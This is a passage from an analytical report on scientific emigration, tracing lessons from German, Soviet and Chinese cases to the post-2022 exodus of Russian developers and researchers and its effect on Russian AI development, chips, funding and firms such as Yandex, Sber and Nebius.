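George Borjas and Kirk Doran's *Which Peers Matter?* (2015) examines the mathematicians who stayed behind. Some of them gained from the emigration because they had fewer rivals in their specialism for posts, money and space in journals. But mathematicians whose very good collaborators left lost the benefit of working directly with them. Waldinger found a similar pattern among physicists and chemists, for whom losing co-authors mattered but losing colleagues who merely worked nearby did not. According to Ganguli and Waldinger's review, Russian doctoral students also fared worse after the exodus, as German ones had in the 1930s.

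The United States gained less from the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated there than it had from the German chemists. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that Americans whose research overlapped with that of the Soviets became less productive. Some moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost output, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased the total. This is probably because universities created few extra jobs for the new arrivals, whereas the number of chemical patents had no such limit. A country can evidently lose valuable scientists without its rivals gaining much.

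#### What $500 could change

In 1993 the financier George Soros paid for emergency grants of $500, about a year's salary at the time, to Soviet scientists. The money had to go out quickly, so the rule was simple. Anyone with at least three papers in recognised journals since 1988 could have a grant, subject to a few conditions on income and time abroad. Scientists with two papers were probably much like those with three, so comparing scientists just below and just above the line shows the effect of the grants.

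Ganguli (2017) reports in *Saving Soviet Science* that more than 28,000 Soviet scientists received grants. For scientists near the cutoff, a grant more than doubled their publications and made them more likely to stay in research, and these effects lasted. At $500 each, the grants cost about $14 million in total.

The grants had mixed effects on emigration. In a 2011 draft, Ganguli found that the individual grants kept scientists in research mainly outside Moscow, where other jobs and funds were scarcer. The grants seem to have reduced emigration only in Moscow, where leaving was easier. A second grant, of $1,000 for the best applicants' research teams, appears to have increased emigration, probably because team leaders who kept publishing remained attractive to foreign universities. Another reason Western governments wanted to keep scientists employed was their fear that weapons specialists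 would sell their knowledge abroad.

### Qian Xuesen

Averages are a poor guide to what one exceptional person can do. The best-known case is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese engineer who emigrated in the opposite direction, from a democracy to an authoritarian state. Qian came to the United States as a student in 1935, earned his doctorate at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers.

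In 1950 the US authorities accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of having been a Communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, they detained him for two weeks and then kept him under surveillance for five years, partly hoping that his knowledge would go out of date. They let him go in 1955, after talks in which China agreed to release American prisoners. A year later he became the first head of China's missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970.

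Nobody can say how long China would have taken to do this without Qian, because he was not the only reason for its progress. The 1960 missile was a copy of a Soviet one, and Soviet advisers had helped to build the programme before Moscow withdrew them that year. The government gave the work priority for money and engineers, and other scientists trained abroad also held leading positions. People remember Qian because the programme succeeded, while returnees who achieved little are not well known.

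Still, Qian's case shows how much a person's value can depend on where they work. The United States had many other rocket engineers, including some it had brought from Germany, and it reached the Moon without him. In 1955 China had almost nobody else who had helped run a large rocket programme. Qian could choose which problems to tackle first and train the people who would solve them. His departure may have advanced China's rocket programme by years while doing little harm to the United States.

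### How far the findings apply to AI

The finding that people matter more than buildings depends partly on how easily a country can replace its equipment. In *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026) studied about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents at research institutions in Europe and North America. The heads of affected laboratories published 16% less on average than similar scientists elsewhere, with no sign of recovery after 20 years. The lasting damage came from losing things the scientists had made themselves, such as instruments and genetically altered animals. Those who lost only equipment they could buy again published less for two years at most.

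AI chips can be replaced as long as someone will sell them. German universities recovered from the bombing because they could rebuild, but a laboratory under export controls may be unable to replace its chips at a price it can afford. Equipment also takes a much larger share of the budget in AI than it did in a 1930s physics institute. For both reasons, Waldinger's four-to-one ratio in favour of people probably overstates their importance relative to equipment in a frontier laboratory. The ratio may be more accurate for small, specialised systems that need few chips.

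Methods also spread faster now that so many papers and so much code are online. AI techniques go out of date quickly, so newcomers have less old knowledge to master. Both should shorten the damage from an exodus, perhaps to a few years instead of half a century. But the German doctoral students of 1934 could also read the leading journals, and they did worse without their professors. Published work evidently did not replace a supervisor who could tell them which problems were worth attempting. Today an emigrant could give some of that advice by video call, if the home government and the new employer allowed it.

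The findings on co-authors may matter more for AI than for the sciences economists studied, because large teams build AI systems. A laboratory could lose several people who worked with few colleagues with little harm to the rest, but suffer badly from losing one who worked with everybody. Wachs (2022) found in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain* that the software developers who left Russia in 2022 had been more active and better connected than those who stayed.

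Keeping strong AI researchers from emigrating would cost far more than the $500 each that Soros's grants gave Soviet scientists. Those grants worked because Soviet salaries had collapsed and there was little other money for research. Foreign companies bid for strong AI researchers, so a government would have to come close to those offers or give the researchers another reason to stay.

These studies count papers, patents and citations, which are good measures of a country's science but may not reflect what an authoritarian government wants. A state can lose a great deal of science and still build a particular weapon. Germany drove out many of its best physicists and mathematicians in the 1930s, but its engineers built the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, and were firing it at London by September 1944.

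## Who left Russia after 2022 and who came back

Russians emigrated in two waves in 2022, one after the invasion of Ukraine in February and a larger one after 21 September, when Vladimir Putin announced a "partial mobilisation" of reservists. A source close to the digital ministry told The Bell that 35,000 IT specialists left in the spring and another 70,000 to 80,000 in the autumn. Men and women left in roughly equal numbers after the invasion, but men outnumbered women two to one after the mobilisation announcement. At the end of the year, most of the ordinary employees who left were still going to visa-free countries, while company owners headed for Cyprus, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and the European Union.

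Nobody knows exactly how many Russians left in total. The Moscow Times' *В Госдуме заявили, что 70% уехавших из России после войны вернулись обратно* (2026) lists estimates of 650,000 from an institute at RANEPA, a state academy, more than 800,000 from the research project Re: Russia, and up to 900,000 from an industrial lobby group. The OutRush researcher Emil Kamalov puts the number at about a million, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Do Incentives Matter When Politics Drive Emigration?* (2026).

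### Developers on GitHub

The most detailed evidence on programmers comes from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Wachs started from a list, compiled in February 2021, of developers who had made at least 100 contributions to public projects over the previous two years. Of these, 15,543 listed a location in Russia on their profiles. He checked these profiles again in June and November 2022, along with those of developers in Belarus, Ukraine and ten other countries in the region, and recorded what had changed. The table shows the results for November.

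| Country in February 2021 | Developers | New country | No valid location | Profile deleted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 15,543 | 11.1% | 13.2% | 3.5% | 27.8% |
| Belarus | 2,343 | 16.8% | 8.8% | 4.1% | 29.7% |
| Ukraine | 6,939 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 3.9% | 10.8% |
| Ten comparison countries | 19,808 | 2.8% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.8% |

About 1,700 developers from Russia, or 11.1%, listed a new country, four times the rate in the comparison countries. Another 13.2% had deleted their location or replaced it with something like "the moon". Some had probably emigrated and didn't want to advertise it. Others may have still been in Russia and worried that a Russian address would put off foreign clients.

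Wachs could not tell whether people who hid their location or deleted their profile had emigrated, so he gave a range of 11% to 30% for emigration from Russia and Belarus together. The low end assumes that they all stayed. The high end assumes that they all left, which gives 28% for Russia and 30% for Belarus. If the Russians in this group emigrated at the same rate as those who still gave a location, the figure for Russia would be about 13%.

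These percentages include people who would have moved anyway. Subtracting the rates in the comparison countries leaves 8% to 20% of Russia's active developers. The original percentages also include anyone who moved in the year before the invasion, because Wachs had no snapshot between February 2021 and June 2022.

The November snapshot probably missed much of the second wave. The share of Russian developers listing a new country rose from 7.4% in June to 11.1% in November. That was a smaller increase than the one before June, although The Bell's source described the autumn wave as twice the size of the spring one. Wachs collected the data only seven weeks after the call-up, when many new emigrants were living in temporary flats and had little reason to edit a profile. The data could also overcount emigrants, since GitHub does not check locations and a freelancer in Russia could claim to live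 in Serbia.

Developers who listed a new country averaged 418 code contributions in 2019 and 2020, against 301 for those who still listed Russia. The medians were closer, at 204 and 171, so a minority of very prolific developers account for part of the gap. The leavers also had more collaborators within Russia, 3.6 on average against 1.4, and 43% of them had worked on projects with developers abroad, compared with 24% of those who stayed. When Wachs removed the leavers from the collaboration network, it broke up more than when he removed the same number of developers at random.

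Part of this difference may come from the method. Busy developers use their profiles to attract work and may update them sooner, so less active emigrants may still appear to be in Russia. The data also don't show how good the code was or whether it had anything to do with AI. Ivan Begtin, who runs a Russian open-data organisation, warned in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) against drawing conclusions about the whole IT industry from GitHub. He thought companies could quickly replace thousands of junior developers but that losing experienced ones would do real damage.

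Of the Russian developers whose new location was known, 12% moved to the United States, 9% to Germany, 7% to Georgia, and 6% each to the Netherlands and Armenia. Foreign contacts seem to have helped people choose where to go. Of those who left, 11.5% moved to a country where they already had a collaborator, compared with an expected 0.4% if they had picked destinations at random. In Georgia, which had only 180 active developers, 169 arrivals from Russia and Belarus nearly doubled the total.

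Belarus lost an even larger share of its developers than Russia, but the war was only one cause. Many IT specialists fled after the government crushed the protests that followed the 2020 presidential election. As Novaya Gazeta Europe points out, the GitHub comparison starts in February 2021, so the Belarusian figure includes a year of departures caused by that crackdown but omits earlier ones. Belarus is therefore better evidence that repression can drive out programmers than of the invasion's effect. Nearly half of the Belarusians who left went to Poland, while no country took more than an eighth of the Russians.

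### Researchers in publication databases

*The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) uses Scopus, a large database of academic papers, to track scientists' moves, counting a change in a researcher's most frequent country of affiliation as a move. Russia had a net loss of about 0.8% of its active researchers a year from 2022 to 2024. Physics, computer science and mathematics were among the worst-affected fields. Most of those who left went to a group of countries that included Germany, the United States and Switzerland, while Armenia, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan became more important destinations. Moves to China and India did not increase significantly.

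A loss of 0.8% a year is close to the worst rate since the mid-1990s, which was almost 0.9% of researchers in 2000, according to Times Higher Education's *Russian brain drain eases but emigrants still most highly cited* (2021).

Over three years, Lovakov's rate adds up to a little over 2% of researchers, far below the 11% of GitHub developers who had listed a new country by late 2022. The two measures are not directly comparable, since Lovakov's is a net figure and the GitHub figure counts only departures. But academics also find it harder to leave at short notice, because they need a university abroad to offer them a post, while a programmer can keep working from a laptop in Tbilisi. Even academics who found posts quickly would not show up in Scopus as having moved until they had published enough papers from their new address.

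In *Frontlines and faultlines*, Ding (2026) applied a stricter test to data from OpenAlex, an open index of research. Scholars count as having left only if they drop every Russian affiliation and do not return to one before the study period ends in 2023. A professor who moves to Berlin but keeps a part-time post in Moscow does not count. Ding found that more than 5,500 scholars left Russia in 2023. Departures had begun to accelerate around 2020, before the full-scale invasion.

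The strict rule avoids counting academic visitors as emigrants, but it is less useful for studying AI talent because Ding includes only people who had published from Russia before 2014, which excludes most researchers who were under 30 when the war began. Taken literally, the paper's formula also counts scholars as departed only if none of their work since 2014 carries a Russian affiliation. That would exclude someone who worked in Moscow until 2022 and then fled, so either Ding's calculation differed from the formula or the 5,500 are not mainly wartime emigrants. Until that is resolved, Lovakov's estimate is safer to use.

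Ding also found that the number of scholars publishing only from Russia fell by more than 60,000 between 2021 and 2023. Scholars drop out of this count in any year when they publish nothing that the index picks up, whether because they have retired, lost access to equipment or journals, or are between papers, so the fall does not measure emigration alone. Even if 5,500 people had left in each of 2022 and 2023, emigration would explain less than a fifth of it.

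Statements by Russian science officials are less reliable than these studies. Nikolay Dolgushin of the Russian Academy of Sciences said before the war that 70,000 highly qualified researchers had left in 2021, up from 12,000 in 2012, but Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Haemorrhaging brains* (2024) could not find the source of these numbers. Bloomberg's *Ukraine War Brain Drain From Putin's Russia Is Far From Over* cites a senior member of the same academy who put the loss at just over 50,000 in five years. By 2025 the academy's president was saying that scholars who left in 2022 were returning in large numbers and that the threat had passed. Goble (2025) contrasts this with a finding from Moscow's HSE University, where Lovakov works, that departures had slowed since 2022 but more researchers were still leaving than arriving.

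### Remote workers and returnees

The Russian government has generally presented the departure of IT workers as temporary. In December 2022 its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 were abroad but that many others had already come back, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Minister*. In April 2024 his ministry announced that two thirds of the tech workers who had left were back, as reported in The Moscow Times' *Two-Thirds of Tech Workers Who Fled Country Have Returned, Russia Says* (2024). By October 2026 a member of the ruling party, Oleg Matveichev, was claiming that about 70% of all wartime emigrants had come home.

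Up to 45% of those who emigrated in 2022 have returned, according to an estimate by the Moscow relocation firm Finion that Meduza reported. Researchers who survey the emigrants find far fewer returns. In the OutRush project, about 8% of emigrants went back to Russia between the summers of 2023 and 2024. Mironenko, in *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?*, quotes the project's researchers as saying that 6% to 8% return each year while roughly the same number leave, so the total abroad hardly changes. RANEPA found that 10% of those who had left after the invasion were living in Russia again.

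Some of this disagreement comes from comparing different periods. OutRush's 8% covers a single year, whereas the ministry's two thirds covers everyone who had returned since the invasion. If 8% of those still abroad went home each year and stayed, about 15% of emigrants would be back after two years and 22% after three. To reach two thirds in two years, 42% would have to return each year, about five times the rate OutRush measured. Returns may well have been faster in the first months, when people who had fled in a panic ran out of money or decided they were unlikely to be drafted.

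Estimates of how many emigrants came back also depend on what counts as a return. An earlier OutRush finding that over 15% had gone back by 2023 included people who did so only temporarily (The Moscow Times, *15% of Russians Who Fled War, Mobilization Have Returned*, 2023). Nearly a quarter of emigrants visited Russia in 2024, and a count based on border crossings could record those visits as returns. Emigrants also move between foreign countries. Over the year that OutRush studied, 58% of those in Georgia and 47% of those in Armenia left, many of them for other countries such as Serbia, compared with only about 1% of those in places like Germany and the United States. Departures from Georgia or Armenia are therefore weak evidence of return to Russia.

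The OutRush survey probably understates the share of emigrants who have returned to Russia. OutRush did not draw its 8,590 respondents at random. Stanford CDDRL considers them likely to be representative because Russian emigrants of all kinds use social media, but opponents of the government are probably keener to answer such a survey than people who left for a quieter life, and they have more to fear from going home. Emigrants who have returned may also be reluctant to reply to researchers based abroad.

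IT workers made up 43% of OutRush's respondents. If the same share held for the lowest estimate of total emigration, 650,000, there would be 280,000 IT workers abroad, nearly three times the minister's figure. OutRush may have reached too many IT workers, or its respondents may call more kinds of work "IT" than the ministry does. The emigration total also includes children and others who do not work and do not appear in the survey.

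The official figures are hard to reconcile even with one another. If 100,000 IT workers were abroad at the end of 2022 and almost none returned after that, two thirds of those who left can have come back only if 300,000 had left. That would be more than a third of the 857,000 tech workers the ministry counted in Russia in 2023, and almost three times the total given by The Bell's source. If instead about 110,000 had left, more than 60,000 would have had to return in the 16 months after the minister spoke. At OutRush's rate, about 10,000 would have returned in that time.

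The ministry also reported that the number of tech workers in Russia grew by 13%, or nearly 100,000 people, in 2023. Returnees may have contributed, but so would new graduates and people who switched careers, and the growth figure doesn't separate these groups.

Matveichev's claim that 70% had returned is less plausible. In July 2024 The Bell used host-country figures to count about 650,000 emigrants who had left since 2022 and not returned. If 70% had gone home by then, about 2.2 million people must have left, over twice the highest estimate. He could be right only if most of the returns happened after that count. The count is also incomplete for countries where programmers went. The Moscow Times' *Around 650k Russian Wartime Emigres Remain Abroad* (2026) notes that Cyprus keeps no tally of Russian arrivals and that Portugal, whose remote-work visa is popular with Russian IT staff, has published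 no residence figures since 2022.

Shadayev's claim that 80% of the IT workers abroad still had Russian employers is more plausible for December 2022, when he made it, than for later. Most of the autumn's emigrants had then been abroad for under three months, and many probably still had their old jobs. Only about 15% of the emigrants in Kamalov and Sergeeva's later surveys had Russian employers, but they had had more time to find local work. No survey has followed the same IT workers over that period, so how quickly they left Russian payrolls is unknown.

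#### GitHub profiles up to 2026

*Catch-Up and Come Home* (Varga, Kollányi and Wachs, 2026) offers a check on return rates that does not depend on officials or volunteers. It combines ten snapshots of GitHub locations taken between 2012 and 2026, and counts developers as returnees if they appeared in one country, then abroad, then in the first country again. Of 18,453 developers who had moved away from Russia, 373 (2%) had returned, compared with 47 of 4,470 (1%) for Belarus and about 5% worldwide.

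These low rates do not disprove the ministry's claim, because the panel has no snapshot from 2022 or 2023. A developer who fled to Kazakhstan in September 2022 and was back in Moscow by the following summer never appears as having left. The panel captures only people who stayed away until at least 2024, and many of them have had two years or less to return.

Varga and colleagues also calculated five-year return rates for emigrants who left early enough to be followed that long. The rate was 3.6% for Russia and 3.2% for Belarus, compared with 6.9% for China and 8.8% worldwide. The Belarusian rate is based on about ten returnees. These emigrants all left before the invasion, so Russia's low rate cannot be explained by the latest exodus alone, though the war may have discouraged them from going back. Poland's rate was 15%, perhaps because European Union citizens can try living at home again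 without losing the right to leave, an assurance that young Russian men do not have.

The longer developers stay abroad, the less likely they are to return. In Varga and colleagues' model, the odds fall by about 11% with each additional year. Russia.Post's *Emigration myths* says the chance of return tends towards zero after two years, but OutRush still found returns of 6% to 8% a year in 2024. Varga and colleagues expect Russia's return rate to fall by another 4% by 2035, because the countries where its emigrants live should grow faster than Russia. Their forecast considers only incomes and leaves out politics, the reason most emigrants give for staying away.

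In a survey that Kamalov presented in January 2026, only about 5% of emigrants said they would return if the war ended and nothing else changed. Adding a political amnesty raised this to 15%, and a democratic government to 40%. Draft exemptions made no difference. People in IT and science were as unwilling as everyone else to return while Russia remained undemocratic. The questions were hypothetical, and people often misjudge what they would do, but the answers give little support to the idea that most programmers are waiting for a ceasefire.

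Emigration may also be picking up again. Meduza's *Four years after Russia’s wartime exodus began, another wave may be starting* (2026) reported in September that Russians were once more leaving en masse. It also reported on a July survey in which sociologists questioned more than 4,000 Meduza readers. Most respondents still in Russia wanted to emigrate, but half of those hoping to go rated their chances of managing it within a year at two out of ten or lower. The survey also included 359 people who had left and returned and 857 who were still abroad. Returnees were therefore 30% of the respondents who had emigrated, but that share can't be applied to emigrants in general, because respondents chose whether to take part and Meduza's readers are hardly typical Russians.

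### How many were AI researchers?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the AI researchers who left Russia after 2022, or of those who came back. The studies of GitHub, Scopus and OpenAlex could in principle produce one by selecting people who worked on machine-learning software or published at AI conferences, but their published results cover only broader groups. The closest is Lovakov's finding that computer science was among the worst-hit fields, but computer science also includes areas such as databases and networks, and many AI engineers in companies never publish.

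The remaining evidence is anecdotal. The economist Konstantin Sonin, whom HSE University dismissed in 2022, said it lost at least 150 academic staff after the invasion. A former professor quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The great Russian brain drain* (2023) said his department eventually lost all its senior researchers, all its foreigners and all but one of its staff with doctorates, and that the university then closed it. Neither account includes the number of people who worked on AI.

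The largest figure directly linked to AI comes from the break-up of Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. Bloomberg reported that most of the business and 26,000 employees stayed in Russia, while a separate company with about 1,300 people in countries such as Finland and Serbia took up AI. The 1,300 include all of the new company's employees, not only researchers, and some may have worked abroad before the war. They are under 5% of the combined workforce, but that percentage is a poor measure of how much of Yandex's AI expertise went with them.

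## What the exodus did to Russian AI

Russia still has a working AI industry. Yandex's browser, which includes an AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to 凤凰网's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary. But BFM.ru's *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Yandex and the state-controlled bank Sber, the country's two leading developers, acknowledged that Russian AI lags behind American and Chinese AI. Emigration is only one possible reason. Sanctions and a shortage of money affected the same companies at the same time, and some of their weaknesses predate the war.

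### Russian models in 2026

Sber released its newest model, GigaChat 4, on 26 November 2026. It can plan a task, work on it for several hours and correct its own mistakes. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and adapt its trained parameters. CNews' *Сбербанк представил GigaChat 4* (2026) reports that Sber published it under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use. It placed in the top group in Sber's own comparison with the world's leading open models, according to ПРАЙМ's *Сбербанк представил новую языковую модель GigaChat 4* (2026). That comparison leaves out the best American models, which are closed. Shortly before the release, Ведомости's *«Сбер» представит крупнейшую российскую языковую модель в конце ноября* (2026) cited expert estimates that the model had cost 4 to 6 billion roubles to develop, or about $50 million to $70 million.

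In late 2025 the best Russian model ranked only 25th even on the Russian-language version of LM Arena, a site where users rate models' answers. It was behind old versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, though GigaChat 4 may since have improved on that result. Russia also came 28th out of 36 countries in a Stanford University index of national AI strength. The Wall Street Journal reported both rankings in an article carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima.

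Most of the other Russian models are built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main ones, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) summarises its findings. The number at the end of a Qwen model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Russian model | Developer | Starting point |
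|---|---|---|
| GigaChat | Sber | Own weights, with a design inspired by China's DeepSeek V3 |
| Alice AI | Yandex | Qwen3-235B |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | Qwen3-32B |
| Cotype | MTS, a mobile operator | Qwen-2.5-32B |
| BerryLM | Wildberries, an online retailer | Qwen |

Russian developers disagree about how much of this work is their own. In July 2026 Sber's head, Herman Gref, accused Yandex of making YandexGPT-5 by fine-tuning Qwen, that is, giving a finished model some extra training. Yandex denied it, according to Respublica. But according to Yandex documentation quoted by IntelliNews, the company began training with Qwen's weights instead of the random numbers a developer would use for an entirely new model. How much Yandex added afterwards is still disputed.

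Accounts of GigaChat also differ. The Moscow Times reported in January 2025 that an earlier version, GigaChat MAX, used DeepSeek's code, and The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* lists Sber among companies reportedly building on Chinese models. These accounts are compatible with the table if Sber borrowed DeepSeek's published design and code but trained the weights itself. Borrowing a design saves research, but the developer still pays for the whole training run.

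Starting from someone else's weights saves much more. Yandex says it cut training time by an order of magnitude, and T-Bank puts its financial savings at up to 90%. It also requires less expertise, because Alibaba's engineers have already dealt with the problems that arose in Qwen's largest training run. A shortage of either chips or senior researchers would lead a country to rely on Qwen, so we can't tell from this practice which shortage is worse.

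Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. On Yandex's cloud platform, the company's own models processed 54% of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in the first half of 2026. Qwen processed 21.2% and DeepSeek 13.5%, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026). These shares understate the dependence on China, because at least one of Yandex's own models started from Qwen.

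### Weaknesses older than the exodus

In 2021, a year before the exodus, a study commissioned by the Russian government found serious problems in the country's AI sector: a shortage of key staff, little venture capital, few sales abroad, dependence on imported products, and slow progress from ideas to products (Buksha, 2025, *Russia at the Forefront of Front-Line AI*). Russia was therefore short of AI specialists even before the invasion of Ukraine, so the departures that followed cannot explain all of any shortage today.

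Russia also made almost none of the hardware that AI needs. Its microelectronics industry collapsed with the Soviet Union. The Russia Program describes the technology companies that emerged afterwards as strong in algorithms, which need no factories, and weak in infrastructure. Two Russian companies designed the Elbrus and Baikal processors, but TSMC made them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped shipments right after the invasion, leaving more than 300,000 finished or half-finished Baikal chips there. For AI, Yandex and Sber bought foreign graphics chips. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), the country's most advanced supercomputers all predate the main sanctions and run mostly on Nvidia's A100 and V100 chips, which are several generations old.

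Russian companies had good AI products before 2022, including a search engine that rivalled Google, voice assistants and self-driving technology. Mironenko says in *How Russia is losing the AI race* that these companies began to explore language models seriously only after ChatGPT's success in late 2022. This slightly understates Yandex's work, since it had published a model with 100 billion parameters that June. But if most of the serious work began after ChatGPT, Russian companies had to build up their teams without free access to chips, just after tens of thousands of programmers had left.

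### Chips, money and people

In 2022 the United States, Taiwan and South Korea banned sales of advanced chips to Russia. The Wall Street Journal's analysis of United Nations trade data found that in 2024 Russia imported 84% fewer graphics processors and other AI chips than before the war. China and Hong Kong supplied 92% of what still arrived, up from 22% in 2021. Official trade data can miss smuggled goods, so the true fall may have been smaller. Russia also still had the chips it already owned, so its total computing power did not fall by 84%.

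For a while, middlemen filled part of the gap. Buksha wrote in June 2025 that Nvidia's H100, then two years old, was still available on the grey market. By July 2026, according to IntelliNews, grey imports had fallen from thousands of servers in 2024 to a few dozen. An AI server commonly holds eight chips, so Russia would now be getting a few hundred chips a year this way. Nvidia can also use delays in network signals to work out which country a chip is running in, and then block the chip.

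China has not replaced these supplies. Gref went there in May 2026 to negotiate for its most modern chips but came back without a deal, according to a Reuters report summarised in Хартия'97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026). Chinese manufacturers serve domestic customers first. Russia's own AI accelerators are due around 2029 or 2030 and are planned to perform worse than Nvidia's current products. Kazakhstan may offer another route to advanced chips. One of its companies has ordered Nvidia's B300 chips for a $2 billion AI centre, and in November its president told Vladimir Putin that Sber and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market, as AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reported. Neither report says Russian companies will be able to use the centre.

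Russia also lacks electricity for data centres. Utilities around Moscow, where most developers work, are refusing to connect new ones. IntelliNews puts the combined capacity of Russian data centres at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while The Russia Program gives 2.6. Even the higher figure is only twice that of a single American AI site near Memphis, which already operates at 1.3 gigawatts. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres that held about 11% of national capacity. Full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

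Money is just as scarce. Russian AI companies raised about $30 million in venture capital in 2024, when OpenAI alone raised more than $6 billion. All Russian companies together have between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware, less than half a percent of the capital spending that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta plan for 2026. In 2019 the Russian government planned to spend 56.8 billion roubles on AI by 2024, but in 2023 it set aside only 24.6 billion for the period to 2030.

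There is much less evidence about the loss of people. A source told Mironenko that at least a few people in important positions on Yandex's language-model team had gone abroad, some to OpenAI. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, estimated in the Wall Street Journal article that 70% to 80% of Russia's most talented AI workers had left. That is far above any measured rate for programmers or scientists. It could be right for a small elite, but as an emigrant she may know more people who left than who stayed.

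#### How much to blame on emigration

These losses came so close together that nobody can separate their effects statistically. The shortages of chips and money are enough to explain why Russia has no frontier model. Even if every engineer had stayed, they would have had to work with ageing supercomputers and a national hardware budget smaller than that of one large American company. The government has a modest target of raising national computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to one exaflop by 2030. One exaflop is equivalent to between about 1,000 and 30,000 H100 chips, depending on the type of arithmetic, while leading American and Chinese companies use hundreds of thousands of chips.

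Russian executives, too, mostly blame a lack of computing power. Yandex's director of AI development, Alexander Krainov, warned in September 2026 that unequal access to it would leave Russia behind, according to BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026). He didn't mention emigration, but that means little, because an executive is unlikely to tell an audience that his best staff have left. Yury Podorozhnyy, a former Russian technology executive who fled to London in 2022, has no such reason to keep quiet, and he also stresses the shortage of chips and the difficulty of buying them at scale.

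Emigration may have done more harm to the models that Russia can afford. The estimates of research output suggested that a laboratory with few chips depends heavily on the people who decide how to use them. GigaChat failed some fairly basic tasks in Novaya Gazeta Europe's tests, and better engineers might have got more out of Sber's old hardware. The failures could also have other causes, such as poor training data or Sber's censorship software, which Mironenko describes as strict enough to make an earlier GigaChat unusable.

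### Yandex and Nebius

Emigrants usually leave their employer's equipment behind, but when Yandex broke up, a group of its engineers left with part of the company. In 2024, Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business to Russian managers and investors for about $5 billion. The price was low because Moscow required owners from "unfriendly" countries to sell at no more than half of market value. The parent kept a data centre in Finland and several young businesses, and renamed itself Nebius Group. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, runs it.

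Nebius now rents out computing power for AI. In *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, the economist Aleksei Kiselev (2026) reports that Nebius signed a contract worth billions of dollars with Microsoft in 2025. He counts the company among the most successful technology businesses with Russian roots, all of which, he says, now operate outside Russia.

Russia lost the skills of Nebius's engineers when they left, but they could not have built Nebius if they had stayed in Moscow. They left with a foreign data centre and a company that could legally buy Nvidia's newest chips and raise money from Western investors. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have won a contract like Nebius's, partly because of sanctions and partly because no global corporation would risk giving Russian state agencies access to its clients' data.

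Nebius's staff can build and run large AI data centres, a skill Russia needs to get the most out of scarce chips. But Nebius mainly sells computing power, so its growth is weak evidence on whether Russia lost the people who knew how to train models. The Yandex business that stayed in Russia kept most of the staff and has continued to release models. Its reliance on Qwen could reflect the departure of senior language-model staff, but T-Bank and MTS, which did not split in this way, also rely on Qwen.

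### Weak institutions as a common cause

Kiselev offers an explanation for both the departures and the companies' weakness. He recalls a panel that Sber held at an economic forum in St Petersburg in 2016, which he helped to organise. Loren Graham, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the panel that Russia had a long record of developing new technology and failing to turn it into business. "You want the milk without the cow," he said. Graham blamed weak property rights, the lack of political competition and the lack of an independent legal system.

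Kiselev thinks little has changed since. Entrepreneurs who cannot defend a company in court have less reason to invest in it and more reason to build the next one abroad. Kiselev compares Russia with Iran, where sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber flourish in the 2010s until members of the elite seized them and many entrepreneurs gave up. The forced discount on Yandex is a milder Russian example. He also points out that Russian spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of the economy since 2010, and that the social network VK has lost more than 80% of its market value in five years despite state support and little competition.

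If this is right, emigration is partly caused by the same institutions that stunt Russian companies, so a simple comparison between countries would exaggerate the damage done by emigration itself. Forcing engineers to stay would then also achieve less than their number suggests, because they would be working for companies that could not make good use of them.

However, this argument does not account for China. Kiselev writes that regimes where a small circle holds all the power are destined for technological stagnation, yet he also names DeepSeek as one of the products transforming the world economy. China, like Russia, lacks independent courts and political competition. Weak institutions may still hold back a country with a small market and few chips, but they cannot by themselves explain Russia's position.

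Timing is also a difficulty for the institutional explanation. Russian courts were no better in 2015 than in 2021, yet Yandex was competing well with Google in the Russian market in those years. Slow-changing institutions are a good explanation for the problems the government's study found in 2021, but sanctions and the exodus better explain why the gap widened so quickly afterwards. Kiselev himself says both widened it.

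### Drones and other military AI

Drone software is a useful comparison because it needs little computing power. Ukrainian jamming can cut a drone off from its operator or from a distant data centre, so its target-recognition software has to run on a small onboard processor. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has given up competing for frontier AI and focuses on practical uses. The report covers events up to March 2026 and draws on Russian documents, more than 150 Telegram channels, captured components and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

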